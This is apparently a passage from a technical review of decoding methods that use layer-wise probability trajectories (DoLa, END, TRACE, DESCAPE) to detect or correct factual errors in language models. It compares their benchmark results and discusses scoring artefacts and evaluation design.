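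Evaluations need to report separate results for non-answers and for wrong answers that begin with the same word as the correct one, such as "Adam Levine" for "Adam Smith". For these wrong answers, the detector should also read the later position, where the names differ.

The number of questions matters because the gain may be small. With 1,000 questions, Gabriel and Wang could not distinguish a difference of 1.6 points from chance in one comparison (p = 0.105), though differences of about 3 points were significant in others. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the statistical error, so detecting a gain of one point could take several thousand questions. In Rana's comparison of near misses, the output ranking did at least as well as the onset layer in most models, which is a reason to expect a gain of one point or less.

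Finally, researchers should report Δ separately for confident answers, such as those with a final probability above 0.9. A trajectory might add little overall because final-layer confidence already detects most errors, but it would still be worth using if it caught some of the rest. If Δ were close to zero for confident answers too, φ would be the better choice because it needs only the output probabilities and no training.

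## Can the trajectories be used to correct answers?

Decoding methods that use trajectories have raised scores on some factual benchmarks, but the gains differ greatly between models, and some come from how the benchmarks are scored. A decoding method changes how a model picks its next token without changing its parameters. If probability changes in late layers reflect factual knowledge, favouring tokens with large gains in those layers should make the model right more often. These methods are a more practical test of the signal than edits that raise support for the right answer, because they don't require an answer key.

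### How DoLa contrasts layers

The approach began with *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which applied the logit lens to the 32-layer LLaMA-7B as it answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The model's distribution was still changing in the last few layers when it predicted "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but it hardly changed after the middle layers for function words such as "was" and "the" or for words copied from the question.

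The researchers checked this on about 3,250 examples from a dataset with labelled names. For each token, they found the earlier layer whose distribution differed most from the final layer's. This was layer 20 or later for 59% of name tokens, compared with 22% of other tokens. The model was reading existing text, so the experiment compares names with other words, not correct names with incorrect ones. The same difference in word type makes the 2024 study of known-fact hallucinations harder to interpret.

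DoLa measures the difference between two layers by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

At every step, it compares the final distribution p_L with those of a set of earlier layers and selects the layer M with the largest divergence. It then scores each token v by how much its probability has grown since that layer:

F(v) = log( p_L(v) / p_M(v) )

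A token is eligible only if its final probability is at least α times that of the top token, with α set to 0.1. Without this limit, a token whose probability grew from one in a billion to one in a million would get a very high score. A softmax over the scores gives the new distribution.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, although Seattle is better known. The probabilities below are invented.

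| Token | Layer M | Last layer | Ratio | DoLa probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| Olympia | 0.02 | 0.36 | 18 | 0.94 |
| the | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0 (below the 0.045 limit) |

Ordinary greedy decoding outputs "Seattle", and DoLa outputs "Olympia". But the calculation doesn't depend on which city is right. If the question had asked for the state's largest city and the numbers had been the same, DoLa would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

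The change also requires the two cities to have different probabilities at layer M. If both probabilities had been 0.001 at that layer, the ratios would be 450 and 360, and "Seattle" would still rank first.

### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the first generation of LLaMA models. The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model judged whether each free-form answer was truthful and whether it was informative. The reply "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative.

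| Model | Truthful and informative | Truthful | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9% → 40.8% | 30.4% → 42.1% | 2.9% → 0.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4% → 44.6% | 38.8% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7% → 49.1% | 62.5% → 56.4% | 38.1% → 8.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8% → 49.2% | 50.2% → 54.3% | 19.1% → 4.8% |

The combined score rose by 12 to 17 points in all four models, but for different reasons. The two smaller models gave more truthful answers. LLaMA-33B mainly stopped declining to answer, and its share of untruthful answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6%.

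DoLa's gains on other benchmarks were smaller. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points on FACTOR, where a model chooses the true continuation of a passage, and by 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning. DoLa increased the time to generate each token by at most 8%.

DoLa used validation data to choose the range of layers it could select from. The upper layers worked best on TruthfulQA, but the lowest range worked best on FACTOR and on the reasoning tasks. Contrasting the final layer with such an early one includes nearly everything the model computes, so the gains on those tasks are weak evidence about late changes in particular.

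TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version. The MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model ranks the true answer first, and MC2 is the share of probability it gives to true answers. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 from 40.6 to 63.8, but Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax for this test alone because the scores were better without it. With the softmax, MC2 was 52.2.

### Did the gains hold for other models?

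Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, explain why the missing softmax matters. A multiple-choice option usually has several tokens, and its score is the sum of their scores. Log-probabilities are never positive, so an extra token cannot raise the sum. Without the softmax, DoLa's scores were all positive, so each extra token raised the sum. Eight tokens scoring 1.5 each would beat four tokens scoring 2 each, by 12 to 8. In several TruthfulQA questions, the right answer was the longest. The researchers could raise the benchmark scores by adding a constant to the final logits and skipping the softmax, without using any earlier layer.

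They then tested DoLa, with the softmax, on ten models from seven families. For each model they searched over ranges of layers and values of α, and reported the best setting, which should favour DoLa.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
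| Mistral v0.1 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1 improved on all three measures. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but got worse on FACTOR. The other eight models gained at most one point on any measure, and some lost several. Even the Llama 1 result is uncertain. In an appendix, this model's best MC1 with α at 0.1 is 25.5%, no better than ordinary decoding, whereas Chuang and colleagues reported 31.9% with the same α and the softmax. The papers do not explain the difference.

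To find out why DoLa failed, Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probabilities of tokens in right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. Both sets of probabilities were low in the early layers and began to rise at the same layer. DoLa divides by the earlier probabilities, so if these are about equally low for both answers, the division does not change which answer ranks higher, as in the second version of the Seattle example. The late jump was present but did not favour the right answer, which agrees with what Kim and colleagues found for emitted tokens on other multiple-choice questions.

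In OLMo, this shared rise was already visible after 100 billion tokens of training. Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' architectures and training stages but could not identify one.

Their tests leave out free-form answers, where DoLa's original gains were largest. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested DoLa on free-form answers from three newer models, to compare it with their own method. With DoLa, the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA fell from 44.4% to 39.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.7% to 34.3% in Qwen2.5-7B, but rose from 41.6% to 43.0% in Mistral-7B. On TriviaQA, word overlap with the accepted answers fell by 3 to 10 points in all three models, although Llama produced more exact matches. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, so these results are weaker evidence than an independent test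 would be.

### Measuring each candidate's rise separately

DoLa contrasts every candidate with the same earlier layer, even if the candidates rise at different depths. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, avoid this by summarising each token's trajectory separately. Their method, called END, takes a token's probabilities over a range of layers, rescales them to sum to one, and computes the entropy of the result:

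q_l(v) = p_l(v) / Σ p_i(v), summed over the layers i in the range

E(v) = −Σ q_l(v) · log q_l(v), summed over the layers l in the range

The paper prints the second formula without its minus sign, but the surrounding explanation requires it. E is low when most of a token's probability is concentrated in a few layers, as it is after a late jump, and high when the probability stays level. The new score is

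e^(−λE(v)) · p_L(v)

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose "Beijing" has a probability of 0.4 at each of four layers, while "London" has almost none at the first three and 0.3 at the last. E is 1.39 for "Beijing" and about 0 for "London". With λ set to 1, their scores are 0.10 and 0.30, so "London" wins.

The example that motivates the method also shows its weakness, because a sharp rise in probability distinguished names from other words but not the correct name from incorrect ones. When Llama-2-7B was about to generate the name Sun Yat-sen, the probability of "Sun" rose sharply in the higher layers, but so did those of "Li", "Ma", "Lin" and "Chen".

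In Llama-2-7B-chat, END raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative from 39.4% to 61.2%. Refusals fell from 20.3% to 5.5%, which accounts for much of the gain, but the share of truthful answers also rose, from 58.4% to 66.7%. In Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 21 points, while the share of truthful answers fell from 73.6% to 70.8%.

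The gains nearly disappeared on multiple-choice questions, which a model cannot decline to answer. They were 0.8 to 0.9 points in Llama-2-7B-chat and at most 0.3 points in the 13B and 70B versions. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose from 44.4% to 46.9% in the 7B model, but they fell in all three newer models on which Ryu and colleagues ran END, from 35.2% to 13.5% in the worst case.

### Choosing a correction from the whole trajectory

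Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, argues that no fixed correction can work because the right answer leads at different depths for different questions. TRACE therefore selects a correction for each question. It works only when someone supplies a list of candidate answers. The model processes the question with each candidate in turn, and the logit lens gives the candidate's average log-probability per token after every layer. What TRACE does next depends on the question and the model:

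- If the candidates' relative scores change across layers in more than one independent way, TRACE finds the layer with the clearest winner. It uses that layer's choice if the last layer is uncertain and has a much smaller lead.
- Otherwise, TRACE computes a number from the model's weights. In nine of the 15 models tested, this number leads it to compute a second score from the slope, largest jump and curvature of each token's trajectory.
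- In the other six models, TRACE uses the scores from layer 0, before any layer has run, if the last layer gives every candidate a low probability.

The second score does not simply reward a jump. Tokens that rise more steeply get more weight on their logits from a set of intermediate and final layers, and less on the final layer alone. TRACE then combines this trajectory score t with the last layer's score b:

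u = (1 − λ) · b + λ · t

If t separates the top two candidates more clearly than b does, λ is 1 or −1. Otherwise it is 0. A value of 1 replaces the last layer's score with t. A value of −1 gives 2b − t, which moves the choice away from the trajectory score. Ranade uses −1 when t gives the last layer's top candidate a score no higher than b does. As a result, a higher t raises a candidate's final score on some questions and lowers it on others.

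With the same settings throughout, TRACE improved MC1 in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by 12.3 points on average. The average gain was 6.7 points on TruthfulQA, 13.1 on HaluEval's question-answering task and 17.0 on its summarisation task. Ranade does not describe using a separate set of questions to choose the settings, and tested variations of the settings on the same 45 combinations.

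Some of the gain cannot come from factual recall. At layer 0, the state at each position holds only the embedding of one token, with no information from the rest of the question. Scores from that layer can reflect which words tend to follow which, but not whether an answer is true. Both HaluEval tasks have only two candidates per question, which rules out the first kind of correction. In the six models that use layer 0, the whole HaluEval gain, which ranges from 2 to 30 points, therefore comes from that layer. The candidates' wording must be enough to identify some of the right answers.

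Correction may also raise scores by weakening a bias towards false summaries, without recovering any facts. Guessing between two candidates gives 50%, but 13 of the 15 models scored below that on the summarisation task before correction, some of them under 30%. A model that scores 30% is consistently biased towards the false summaries, perhaps because of their style. Reversing all its choices would raise its score to 70%, so a method that only weakens the bias can still produce a large gain.

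The TruthfulQA results are more relevant to trajectories because most of those questions have several candidate answers. In one example, about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake, all 15 models chose an astrological stereotype at the last layer. In 12 of them, TRACE changed the choice to the true answer, that zodiac signs and personality are unrelated. The layer it selected ranged from 3 in LLaMA-13B to 31 in Qwen3-30B, so even for a single question, it is hard to predict the depth at which the true answer ranks first.

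### Abnormal spikes at hallucinated tokens

Ryu and colleagues use an attribution signal, not a token probability read at successive layers. It measures how much a token's final probability depends on one band of MLP blocks:

δ(v) = log p(v) − log p_ablated(v)

Here p(v) is the token's normal output probability, and p_ablated(v) is its probability when the researchers set those blocks' outputs to zero. If this lowers a name's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, δ is log 6, or about 1.8. If it lowers the probability of "the" from 0.6 to 0.55, δ is about 0.09.

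The researchers removed one group of neighbouring MLP blocks at a time and chose the band whose removal most reduced the probability of known answers. This band was layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 20–26 in Mistral-7B. The signal was high for names and numbers and close to zero for function words.

Abnormally high values were more frequent at hallucinated tokens than at other tokens in all three models. In the paper's illustration, the value spikes when a model writes "Finland" instead of the correct answer, "Estonia". This fits poorly with a simple version of the retrieval hypothesis, in which a large contribution from the layers that supply facts should be a sign of a correct answer. But if the other tokens include function words, some of the difference would be due to word type rather than error.

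The decoding method, DESCAPE, trains a small network to predict δ from one run of the model. It then lowers the log-probability of tokens with very high predicted δ and raises it for tokens in a moderate range. DESCAPE keeps several partial answers at each step, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary beam search, which also keeps several but doesn't use δ.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
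|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 44.9 → 48.5 | 42.6 → 43.4 | 41.5 → 42.2 |
| FActScore, accuracy of claims in longer texts | 44.9 → 67.2 | 48.2 → 47.9 | 41.4 → 40.8 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 53.6 → 39.8 | 41.2 → 41.2 | 48.4 → 49.6 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 7.7 → 1.8 | 0.4 → 0.5 | 8.0 → 8.0 |

The differences are about one point or less except in Llama's results, which include both the largest gain and the largest losses. Evidently, a signal can differ on average between hallucinated and other tokens and still help little in choosing the next token.

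### What a gain in accuracy says about detection

A decoding method's net gain is the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong. The net gain does not show how well the method identifies which answers are wrong, which is what a detector has to do.

TRACE's results on TruthfulQA show how little the gain reveals. Averaged over the 15 models, the last layer chose the true answer on about 30% of questions. The first kind of correction changed the choice on 37% of questions and raised accuracy by about 6 points. Those figures fit two very different cases:

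| Original choice → new choice | Every change replaces a wrong answer | Changes fall on right and wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 6% of questions | 17% |
| Right → wrong | 0% | 11% |
| Wrong → wrong | 31% | 9% |
| Net gain | 6 points | 6 points |

In the first case, a change of answer would be a reliable sign that the original was wrong. In the second, flagging the answers that changed would be no better than flagging 37% of the answers at random. Ranade reports only the net gain, so the results do not show which case is closer to the truth.

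A method can also raise average accuracy by correcting a bias that affects every question, such as a preference for short answers or for declining to answer. It would then adjust right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so the size of the adjustment would not show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

A signal could also detect errors well and be useless for correcting them. If a model has never learned someone's birthplace, a detector might flag the city it names, but contrasting layers will not supply the right one. DoLa's failure on newer models is therefore not direct evidence against detection. DoLa needs the probabilities of right and wrong candidates for the same question to rise differently across layers, whereas a detector compares the tokens the model emits for different questions.

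A direct test would use the layer contrast as a risk score for the model's own answers. Yang and colleagues came closest by giving their classifier a DoLa feature, but they did not compare it with the last layer alone.
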